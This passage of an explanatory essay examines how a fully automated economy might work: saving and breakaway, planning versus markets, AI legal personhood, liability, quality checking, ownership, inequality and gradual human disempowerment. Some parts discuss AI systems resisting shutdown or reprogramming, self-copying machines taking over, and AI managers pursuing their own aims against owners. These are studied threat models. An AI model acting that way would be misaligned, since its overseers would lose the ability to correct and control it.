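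The same economy never reaches breakaway if owners and workers instead both save 30% of their income. Total saving starts at 30, above the 21 needed, but saving from machine income is only 15. As automation reduces output, total saving falls to 27 at 50% automation and to 25.5 at 75%, where 30 is needed. At about 63% automation, saving is no longer enough to fund more.

#### How much the model can tell

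In the model, breakaway can occur while output falls, but firms would have little reason to follow the path in the table for long. Edhan and Hellman take the required pace of automation as given instead of deriving it from firms' choices. A firm might accept lower output for a while if it expected better machines soon, or if a government paid it to automate. More artificial labour would remove the problem, because if M rose from 64 to 144, each further step of automation would raise output.

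In the model, more artificial labour always increases saving from machine income, but its effect on wages depends on how easily machines replace people. When ordinary capital receives 40% of income, adding artificial labour raises wages if the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below 2.5, and lowers them if it is above. An economy could therefore stop needing workers' savings while their wages were still rising. Investors might also reduce their reliance on those savings before breakaway is secure, because they expect wages to fall later and changing their sources of finance takes time.

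The model assumes that savers' money always goes into investment, which Imas doubts. High saving by machine owners makes breakaway easier, but it also makes a slump more likely if investment stops being profitable. The model assigns saving rates to kinds of income, not kinds of people, so if a retired nurse reinvests the dividends from a robot company, that money counts as saving from machine income. Automation could therefore become independent of wages while ordinary people still supplied much of the finance, if they owned enough of the machines.

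## What laws and institutions would an economy without workers need?

An economy without workers would still need ways to own property, make contracts, make payments, compensate people for harm, settle disputes, check quality and collect taxes. Software can already do parts of these jobs, but in 2026 a person, or a company that people control, has to be legally responsible for the result. Lawmakers could change most of the rules that require this. The economy would also need an aim, and machines can't work out what people want from production data alone.

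### Plan or market

A single computer system that ran every factory could plan production centrally, without firms that sign contracts or pay one another. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) compares this system with competing agents in an economy without workers. It uses a theorem by Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet economist who developed linear programming in 1939 to help planners and companies get the most from limited resources. According to the theorem, the best central plan looks much like a competitive market.

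The model consists of commodities and of processes that turn some commodities into others. The net output of commodity i is

x_i = E_i + Σ z_k × (Out_ki − In_ki), summed over every process k

E_i is the natural supply of the commodity, and z_k is the rate at which process k runs. Out_ki and In_ki are the amounts of it that process k makes and uses when its rate is one. Net output can't be negative, because processes can't use more of a commodity than the economy has. The planner looks for the rates that give consumers the most valuable output, valued at the prices they pay.

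Some commodities, such as car engines, never reach consumers, so they have no consumer price. By Kantorovich's theorem, a plan cannot be improved by any small change if and only if these commodities can be given prices at which every active process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

For example, take an economy with 100 units of electricity and 150 robot-hours a day, where people pay $5 for a loaf of bread. A hot oven uses 2 units of electricity and 1 robot-hour per loaf, and a slow oven uses 1 unit and 3 robot-hours. Either oven alone could make 50 loaves a day before the electricity or robot-hours ran out, but together they can make 70.

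| Robot-hours a day | Best plan | Price of electricity | Price of a robot-hour | Cost per loaf, hot oven | Cost per loaf, slow oven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 30 hot, 40 slow | $2 | $1 | $5 | $5 |
| 400 | 0 hot, 100 slow | $5 | $0 | $10 | $5 |

In the first row, both ovens run and both break even. In the second, robots are so plentiful that an extra hour of their time is worth nothing, and only electricity is scarce. The hot oven would lose $5 on every loaf, so it stays idle. The software running each oven needs only the prices, not the whole plan.

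People still earn income when a business breaks even. In the first row, people pay $350 for bread, of which $200 goes to the owners of the electricity and $150 to the owners of the robots.

The theorem leaves a lot for other institutions to do. An oven that breaks even makes no profit however much it bakes, so prices alone don't settle how much each oven should bake. McAllester also points out that the theorem describes one moment, while a real economy would have to keep adjusting as technology changed. A plan can also pass the test while missing a product people would love, because a product nobody sells yet has no consumer price.

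The $5 in the example comes from outside the system. McAllester compares buying to voting on what the economy should produce, and concedes that rich people get more votes. McAllester thinks prices would reflect human values better if every consumer had the same basic income. If people had no money, the same mathematics would still work, but prices would reflect the values of whoever did have money.

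Prices can also stop reflecting what people want when AI agents do the shopping. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains that random mistakes by shopping agents would largely cancel out in a big market, but a shared bias towards certain sellers would not. Pricing algorithms can also learn to keep prices high without being told to collude, so firms might make a profit where the theorem assumes they only break even.

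Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, in which machines can make either consumer goods or copies of themselves. If the market can't perfectly distinguish normal machines from "mutants" that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over. In the end, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and people consume nothing. The result is theoretical, but it shows how a closed loop of machines could start by accident, which Scott Alexander thought was the only way it could.

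### Owning and contracting

Today, people, companies and governments own all machines. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) notes that AI systems are the property of the companies that create them. An AI can still negotiate a deal, because the contract binds whoever the AI acts for. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) argues against giving AI any legal status of its own, since electronic agents already trade on people's behalf without it.

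The simplest arrangement for an economy without workers would be companies that people own and software runs. Owning shares isn't work, but serving as a director is, and Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires directors to be natural persons. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", that would avoid this problem. It would have identifiable human owners and AI managers, and could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name.

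#### A company with no members

A company without owners would go further, because software would control property that no human owned. Such a company would depend on legal personality, a status that allows its holder to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) cites the legal theorist Kurki's view that this status is a bundle of separate rights and duties, which lawmakers can combine in different ways. On this view, they could give an AI the right to own a lorry without giving it the right to marry.

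The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that American law may already allow something close to this. A limited liability company follows its operating agreement, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains Bayern's argument that this agreement can give legal effect to the states of an algorithm. A founder could create a company, write an agreement that commits it to follow a program's output, and then leave. The company would then have no members, and the program would in effect own property through it.

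The founder's departure is the weakest step, because under the model law that many states follow, a company normally dissolves after 90 days without members. A court would have to accept that the operating agreement can override this rule. *Operational Agency* (2026) accepts that an algorithm can control such a company in practice, but reports critics' fear that developers would use an AI "person" to avoid liability.

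No AI has legal personality yet, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. The closest existing laws cover decentralised autonomous organisations, whose rules run as software on a blockchain. Wyoming has let these organisations register as limited liability companies since 2021, and a 2022 law in the Marshall Islands lets them become legal persons, but in both places the legal person is the organisation rather than the software.

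Argentina may go further. On 29 May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to reform company law, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill would create a "non-human corporation" that AI agents could run without any shareholders. But The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that even the most autonomous version would need a human representative for acts that require a signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the corporation's obligations at formation. It would also need a human compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply. The bill had not become law by late September.

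#### Laws against it

American states have mostly moved the other way. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that deny AI legal personality, declare that it can't be conscious, or both, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Such bills have passed in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Oklahoma's House approved one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). In September a Kentucky legislator proposed another, which would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

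Most of these bills would still allow software to run companies that humans own. Ohio's might not, because it would deny AI systems legal rights as managers as well as property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*.

#### The case for AI rights

Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems with goals of their own should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, because this would make people safer. Today, a company can switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from the company's. A capable AI would therefore have a reason to resist, and people would have a reason to strike first.

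To illustrate their argument, suppose each side gets 2 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Now suppose trade adds 5 to each side's result as long as both keep the peace. Each side gets 7 from peace and still only 3 from attacking a peaceful partner, so neither gains by breaking the peace.

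A right not to be switched off would not have the same effect, because it would make the AI better off at people's expense, and people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more powerful. Trade, by contrast, makes both sides better off, and courts can enforce each small contract.

The argument depends on how much people have to offer. If an AI could get 10 by seizing everything, a peace worth 7 wouldn't deter it. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may keep a comparative advantage in some work even when AI is better at everything, but this guarantees only that trade has some value, which could be less than the gain from conquest. Even in the first example, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. Property rights would also let AI systems accumulate wealth legally, which *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* mentions as a possible danger. I find the argument reasonable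 for AI systems roughly as powerful as people, and much weaker for ones that could easily defeat them.

### Identity, records and payment

A baker who cheats customers can't easily come back the next day as somebody else, but software can copy itself, merge with other software or disappear. Hadfield and Koh point out that states had to create legal identity for people too. In the 4th century BCE, the Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames to tax people. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or use the courts to enforce contracts. In September 2025, they wrote that AI agents had no comparable registration system.

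Arbel and colleagues separate the problem of connecting each action to a responsible person, much as banks must know their customers, from that of telling AI agents apart so that a penalty falls on the one that caused the harm. They propose that every act of an A-corp require a digital certificate unique to that company. Its AI managers would have good reason to guard the certificate, because anyone who had it could spend the company's money. Companies that shared control carelessly would run out of money and computing power.

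This would probably produce companies with consistent goals, but competition also rewards companies that hide the harm they do. Arbel and colleagues accept that companies would not adopt the system widely enough unless the law required it.

Lawmakers would also have to decide how long an agent's record should last. If records last forever, one accident could shut an agent out of the market permanently, but if agents can erase or falsify their records, they have an incentive to cheat. Contracts also never cover everything. A contract to deliver bread "in the morning" doesn't rule out 3 a.m., but a human baker knows what the café means. Hadfield and Koh list this grasp of unwritten norms among the things developers still need to work out how to build.

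Payment systems for AI agents are more developed. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released x402, which lets a program pay a website in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar. In September 2025 Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, in which customers digitally sign a "mandate" that states what an agent may buy. The same month, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe let American users of ChatGPT buy from some online shops inside the chat.

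Google and OpenAI designed their systems for agents that spend a human customer's money. With stablecoins, any person or program that has the secret key can spend the money. Software can therefore control money before any law allows it to own money.

### Answering for harm

When a company harms someone, it pays damages, and its managers may lose their jobs or go to prison. Courts usually hold people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen or prevented. Hadfield and Koh warn that this standard works poorly for AI agents, because a user who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" can't foresee how it will try. They describe two solutions. Every agent could have a registered person or company that is liable for everything it does, or agents could be legal persons with assets that a court can seize.

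Argentina's president, Javier Milei, defended the second approach against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had objected that nobody can send an AI to prison. In Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), Milei replied that a legal person at least has assets that victims can claim. He added that if bankruptcy is like death for an AI, as Harari had also argued, AI-run companies should be more careful than human executives.

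Milei is right that victims need something to claim against, but bankruptcy is a weak deterrent for a company with few assets. A company with $1 million might consider a project with a 90% chance of earning $2 million and a 10% chance of causing $100 million of damage. Its owners can lose no more than $1 million, so on average they gain $1.7 million, while society as a whole loses $8.2 million. Companies run by people have the same incentive, but their managers also risk prison. Lawmakers could require AI-run companies to hold enough capital or insurance to cover the harm they might do.

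### Settling disputes

In a contract dispute, courts decide who is right and make the loser comply. Software can help with the first task. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator to review its work. States needn't run such systems themselves. Hadfield and Koh note that private institutions did much to support trade before the modern regulatory state existed, and medieval merchants had private judges.

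Compliance is harder to automate. A program can hold a buyer's payment for flour and release it on delivery, but it needs reliable information about whether the flour was mouldy. If a company refuses to hand over a factory, somebody has to be able to take it by force. At present, states have that power. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that no court could enforce a promise between people and AI not to destroy each other, since there might be nobody left to bring a case.

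### Checking quality

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the scarce input once AI can do most work cheaply. The cost of doing a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking it depends on experts' time. In their model, it equals

expert's wage × time until mistakes show ÷ expert's experience

People can spot an arithmetic error immediately, but they may need years to see that a company's strategy is bad. More experienced checkers work faster, but their higher fees may still raise the total cost of checking.

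The supply of people who can check AI's work may shrink as well. Juniors learn to spot mistakes by doing routine work, which AI takes over first. Whenever experts correct an AI, they create the data that trains their replacements.

Hidden errors can accumulate while measured output rises quickly. In the example below, AI writes reports that sell for $1,000 each. One in twenty contains a serious mistake, which eventually costs someone $30,000 unless an expert catches it. Experts can check 500 reports a month.

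| Reports a month | Unchecked | Hidden mistakes | Measured output | Output minus later damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 25 | $1 million | $0.25 million |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 475 | $10 million | −$4.25 million |

Measured output grows tenfold, but the economy ends up worse off. Catalini and colleagues call the extreme version of this a "Hollow Economy". A firm that has to pay only a tenth of the damage from an unchecked report may still profit, because the report costs it $150 on average and earns $1,000. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour stricter liability, and expect successful firms to sell insured results instead of raw AI output.

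#### Can machines check machines?

In an economy without workers, machines would have to check what other machines make, because checking is work. Customers could still return stale bread, but they wouldn't notice that a bridge was weak until it collapsed.

Machines are good at checking work when there is an exact rule for what counts as correct. A simple program can confirm a long mathematical proof by testing each step, even if a far more complex system found the proof. Digital signatures can show which model produced a report and what data it used, but not whether the report is right.

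Elsewhere, much depends on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose an AI gets 5% of reports wrong. If the checker misses 10% of those mistakes, 0.5% of all reports go out with an error. If the checker has similar training and misses 60% of them, 3% of all reports go out with an error, and adding an identical second checker doesn't help. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checking can therefore create false confidence, as the Center for AI Safety's overly lenient AI judge could have done.

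This is a serious problem, but it probably won't limit output permanently. Catalini and colleagues treat checking as limited by human time, but developers can build AI checkers trained differently from the systems they check, and sensors can measure how a bridge holds up under load before anyone drives over it. Errors that take decades to appear would still be hard to catch, as they already are for people.

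### Taxing

Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages. Without wages, that revenue would have to come from taxes on profits, land, energy or spending. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, and 60% of income goes to wages and the rest to profits. It collects 26% of all income. If wages disappeared and all income went to profits, it would collect 20%, and it could make up the difference by raising the tax on profits to 26%.

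The calculation is easy, but collecting the money may be hard. A company that is mostly software can choose where to register, and Argentina's government hopes to attract AI companies with a low corporate tax rate and looser rules. Mines, power plants and land can't move, so they would be easier to tax. Software could file and check the returns, but a tax authority would still need to know who owned what, which is another reason to register AI-run companies.

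*Artificial Intelligence and natural stupidity* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) raises the question of whether robot companies that pay tax could also demand the vote. Tax law would not force a government to agree, since ordinary companies already pay tax without voting.

### Which functions need a person?

Most of the human roles in this list exist because current law requires them. Delaware could allow software directors, Argentina could drop its requirement for a human promoter, and insurers could pay victims without any person taking the blame. An economy could produce goods without such rules, though lawmakers may have good reasons to keep them, particularly while AI systems remain hard to predict.

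Other roles depend on what people value, since a defendant may want a human judge however accurate a machine's verdicts are.

Only one function on the list needs people by its nature, which is supplying information about what people want, such as the $5 in Kantorovich's problem. Machines can predict what people will buy, often very well, but those predictions are right or wrong only because people have wants of their own. An economy could run without this information, as the mutant machines do in Ely and Szentes's model, but it would no longer produce anything for people.

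## Would people keep ownership and control?

People who no longer work could still live well if they owned the machines. Retirees already live on savings, pensions and property, and firms compete to sell to them. But owners can lose this position gradually, and legal ownership of a machine is of little use if nobody can make it do what its owner wants.

### Living off a shrinking share

Sharma's ownership result describes how an owner can fall behind without making a single bad investment. If wealth earns exactly the economy's growth rate, anyone who spends part of it owns a falling share of the total. For someone who spends a fraction c of their wealth each year, the share after t years is

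original share × e^(−ct)

Spending 2% a year leaves 37% of the original share after 50 years and 14% after 100.

A person whose share of the economy's wealth is falling can still buy more every year. Suppose the economy grows by 5% a year, and a woman with $1 million earns a 5% return but spends 2% of her wealth annually. Her wealth grows by 3% a year, even though her share falls.

| Year | Size of the economy | Her share, compared with the start | Her yearly spending |
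|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | $20,000 |
| 50 | 12 | 37% | $90,000 |
| 100 | 148 | 14% | $402,000 |

Her spending would shrink only if the percentage of her wealth she spent exceeded the economy's growth rate. In an industrial explosion, she could spend a far larger percentage without this happening. Binder calculates that if an economy reinvested half its output, both the economy and the goods reaching people would double every 20 months.

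The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that even a minute share of an astronomically large economy would be a fortune. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that this does not hold if food or other essentials stay scarce while everything else grows, because their prices rise too. If the price of land rose in step with the economy, the woman in the table could afford only 14% as much land after a century, however many robots she could buy. Political influence may work like land, since a donor has to outspend rivals rather than reach a fixed sum.

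The result also depends on what other owners do. In the steel and robot economy, a robot earns its owner 57% a year. If all owners reinvest everything, the economy also grows by 57%, and anyone who spends ends up with a smaller share of total wealth. But if households take half the new robots to cook and clean, growth drops to 23% while the return stays at 57%. An owner can then spend a third of their wealth every year and keep the same share. People as a group would therefore lose share only to an owner that saved more or earned more than they did, such as a state preparing for war or a company that never paid dividends.

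### Inequality among people

Differences in saving matter just as much between individuals. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future. In the past, when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose because machines needed workers. Full automation would end this check on inequality, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

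Most people would enter such an economy with very little. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income and 0.75 for US wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the US figure to rise above 0.75 because poorer Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which don't help make robots.

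Inequality might then stay where it was. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that AI will give everyone equally good investment advice, so all fortunes will grow at the same rate and their ranking will not change. Trammell and Patel instead expect the gap to keep widening, partly because the fastest-growing firms are often closed to small investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Earning two percentage points less each year has the same effect as spending 2% of one's wealth a year. After 50 years, the poorer investor's wealth relative to the richer one's would be 37% of what it was at the start. A family that squandered its fortune could not earn it back by working.

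Poor countries would face a similar problem. They have often grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment and employing underused workers more productively, but this strategy would no longer help if machines could do the work anywhere. Income from natural resources would be a weak substitute, since it makes up only about 5% of world income.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it will approach 100%. Unless machines become perfect substitutes for people, that would require capital to keep growing faster than labour forever, and investors would fund that growth only if returns stayed high enough. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% annual return, the next machine must earn at least 33% a year, however many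 already exist. If it can't, capital's share might stop rising at 70% or 80%.

Binder's growth estimates suggest that returns could exceed this threshold for a while, but only after machines can do all the work. Albrecht is mainly concerned with the decades before that, when a tax on capital could hurt the workers it was supposed to help. Suppose savers require a 4% return after tax. If the government takes half the return, a machine has to earn 8% before tax, so firms buy fewer machines, each worker has less equipment, and wages fall. An international agreement could stop owners moving their capital abroad, but it couldn't stop them spending their money instead of investing it. This is a good objection to a heavy capital tax now. It is much weaker once wages are a tiny part of income, though the tax would still slow growth.

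### Can households insure themselves?

Someone who expects to lose their job to AI could buy shares in AI companies, which should rise if that happens. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this idea. Chen wrote the specification and preface, and AI agents generated most of the rest. In the model, a singularity raises total consumption but sharply reduces the portion that goes to ordinary households, so they pay extra for AI shares. If households expect a 1% chance of a singularity each year and no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their annual dividend, compared with 13.3 times for other shares.

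These shares provide only partial insurance because many of the gains go to founders, early investors and companies that don't exist yet. Households also can't all insure themselves by trading the same public shares with one another, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Chen's model assumes how much households lose instead of calculating it from what they own, so it can't show how well any particular portfolio would protect them.

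Government transfers could do more. Suppose households consume 70 out of a total of 100. If a singularity multiplies the total by ten but cuts their share to 3.5%, they consume 35. A 30% tax on the other 965 raises about 290. Even if the government wastes 27% of that revenue, households end up with about 246, or 3.5 times what they had before.

Chen also concludes that households might sensibly try to block AI that would raise total output, because they can't insure themselves against losing from it. According to the preface, the formal version of this result is wrong as written and holds only if the model leaves out the risk of extinction. The basic idea is still plausible, because people with no stake in a boom have good reason to oppose it.

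### A few owners, or owners in name only

People could lose out in two ways. A few of them might own nearly all the machines, or the machines might stop serving their legal owners, even the rich ones. Redistribution could solve the first problem but would do little about the second, because a government couldn't tax machines it didn't control.

Most economic models assume that the second problem never arises. Trammell and Patel discuss which people's heirs will own the world. Chen includes a chance of extinction, but otherwise the gains go to human "AI owners". Albrecht divides output between workers and the owners of capital, and Imas asks only whether owners will spend what they receive. Restrepo calculates how much income goes to computing power, but not whether its owner can collect it. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that debates of this kind often depend on unstated key assumptions.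 The assumption that machines will stay under human control is a good example.

The writer Ben Thompson responded to Trammell and Patel in *AI and the Human Condition*. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine AI dominating everything while property law stays the same. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) argues that people would not stay in charge by default in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all the capital at the start.

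In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, one of the people behind the "gradual disempowerment" argument discussed below explains how that might happen without theft. Fast progress keeps creating new kinds of capital, and AI systems would know better than people which kinds will matter. Human investors' returns would then stay below the economy's growth rate, and their share would shrink even faster than in Sharma's result. AI systems could become the new owners only if the law let them own property or if they controlled companies with no effective owner.

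Human owners have reasons to prevent this. Arbel and colleagues point out that the owner of an AI-run company won't want the AI to spend the company's assets on its own aims. This is a real safeguard when the owner can tell what the AI is doing, but a much weaker one when the AI is far more capable than the shareholders and always has a convincing reason to reinvest the profits.

### Would governments still need their citizens?

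Even if machines obey their owners, governments may have less reason to listen to people who own little. Binder compares an automated economy with an oil state. Governments have needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gives citizens some hold over them. A ruler funded by oil can ignore the public, and automation could put every government in that position. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar argument the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the hypothesis that countries rich in natural resources tend to have less democracy, slower development and weaker civil liberties. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes both.

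The comparison is useful, but oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Existing institutions evidently matter a lot. But Norway still taxes wages and relies on human soldiers and officials, so its example doesn't show that democracy can survive when the state needs neither wage taxes nor human labor.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a worse outcome as extreme and unlikely but possible. In this scenario, competing governments give AI companies special treatment, and these companies absorb much of the energy and transport industries. They can then pressure a whole country by cutting off its access to AI. The rich no longer need educated workers or a large army, so they have no selfish reason to support public schools or a basic income. Carvalho notes that industrial countries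 built welfare states partly to head off socialist revolutions, which a government with robot soldiers would have less reason to fear. People might also stop learning difficult skills once AI does everything better, which would make them even easier to replace.

In this scenario, market concentration depends on how hard it is for rivals to copy the leading AI systems. If catching up is easy, no company can cut off a country for long. The political argument doesn't depend on concentration, because thousands of competing owners could manage without workers just as well as five could.

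Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that redistribution should become easier, because governments would no longer have to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They also suggest that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce, and that AI may spread this ability widely, for example by helping more people make biological weapons. The same commenter replies that such weapons mainly threaten people, not a state that runs on machines, and that a government would have every reason to control a population this dangerous. The reply is convincing, and democracy would have a terrible foundation if it depended on citizens being able to threaten mass murder.

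### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, combine the economic and political arguments into a broader one. They argue that people could lose control without any sudden takeover by AI:

1. Economies, governments and culture currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply because these systems can't work without them.
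3. As AI replaces human work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one area spread to others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law and the new law makes it richer.
6. Eventually people may be unable to direct resources or influence what happens, and might not even be able to meet their basic needs.

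The second step is the most original. Governments depend on soldiers who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and newspapers depend on journalists who may refuse to print a lie. Nobody designed these checks, so people may not think to replace them when machines take over the work. Culture matters too, because AI-made entertainment and AI companions might shape what people want, and so steer how they vote and shop even when they choose freely.

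Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power from an absolute one. The woman in the table suffers a relative loss, since she owns a smaller share of the economy but consumes more. In an absolute loss, people can no longer secure what they need. A relative loss might lead to an absolute one if the new owners wanted the same land and energy and could outbid everyone else.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, argues in an interview with Robert Wiblin that all this could happen even if every AI did exactly what it was told. Each AI would serve the firm or ministry that used it, but nobody would have told it to look after people in general. He thinks democracy spread largely because countries that educated their citizens and gave them rights had stronger armies and economies.

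#### Do law, votes and property hold?

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital and receive a large income from it. They could hire highly capable AI to advise them and replace any system that served them badly. Voters could also still remove a government when things went visibly wrong.

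These replies show that people wouldn't automatically lose everything when they lost their jobs. But the post concedes that only a small fraction of people would own much capital. Everyone else would depend on the state, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution moves the burden from the economy to politics. Someone who receives a benefit instead of wages is safe only as long as the government keeps paying.

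People may also see a problem and be unable to fix it. Companies that would all prefer to wait may still automate because their rivals do, and so may governments. Law can solve such problems when one authority covers all the competitors, which is much easier within a country than between countries.

The argument also depends on AI improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted progress as an assumption that such scenarios share. If progress stalled while institutions still needed many people, those people would keep much of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues make a strong case that human influence would weaken under full automation. Their case that it would disappear is much less certain, because nobody has seen how courts and elections function in a country that doesn't need its citizens' work.

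### What each remedy would preserve

A monthly payment protects people's income, but it doesn't give them a stake in the machines or any new influence over the government that pays it.

| Remedy | Income | Ownership | A say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Yes, while the government pays | No | No |
| Tax on capital | Yes, if the government pays out the money | Only if it gives people capital | Indirectly, by limiting large fortunes |
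| Public wealth fund | Yes, if it pays dividends | Collectively, through the state | Only if citizens control the state |
| Shares for each person | Yes | Yes | Some, through shareholders' votes |
| Reserved human decisions | No | No | Yes |

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, think mass unemployment would call for both a basic income and a wealth tax. Carvalho's objection applies most directly to the basic income, because rich people who didn't need workers would gain nothing from supporting it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore argues that governments should pass taxes on AI while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. Passing them early would help, but a later government could repeal them.

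Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. Owners could avoid it by investing in other countries, and fast growth would make avoidance much easier. Suppose one of two equally large countries raises its tax and all new investment goes to the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax one in around a decade. If capital earns 100%, this will take less than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore want the tax to be global, but they admit that a tax haven full of robot factories might soon become too powerful for other countries to punish. Taxing land and other natural resources instead would raise too little to limit inequality, because only a small share of income comes from them.

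Imas prefers a public wealth fund, which would give everyone a stake in capital without discouraging investment, as a tax on AI companies might. Alaska's fund, created in 1976, invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. To start a fund for AI, a government without similar revenue would have to tax, borrow or require companies to hand over shares. Alaskans can't sell their stake, so they can't squander it, but politicians decide how much to pay out each year. The United Arab Emirates, which Imas also mentions, has enormous public funds and hereditary rulers, so public ownership doesn't guarantee the public a say.

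Giving people shares of their own would make them less dependent on politicians. Trammell and Patel suggest subsidizing small inheritances, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. They also consider limiting how quickly people can spend their capital, because someone who spent it all would have no wages to fall back on. Another option they consider is requiring the richest to spend a minimum amount, so that their fortunes don't outgrow everyone else's. People with diversified shares would still have to trust the companies' managers, and millions of small shareholders rarely control a company in practice. Carvalho's preferred tool, competition policy, could help by stopping a few companies from absorbing the rest.

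Reserving some decisions for people deals most directly with the loss of control. A country could require human judges, legislators and company directors, or insist that a human officer approve any use of force against its citizens. O'Neill and colleagues would also favour AI that works as a tool over AI that acts independently. Such rules become a formality unless the people approving decisions understand them and can refuse without losing their jobs. The rules also slow decisions. A court can tolerate a week's delay, but an army that waits an hour for a human officer may lose to one that doesn't, so countries would probably have to agree with each other on military limits.
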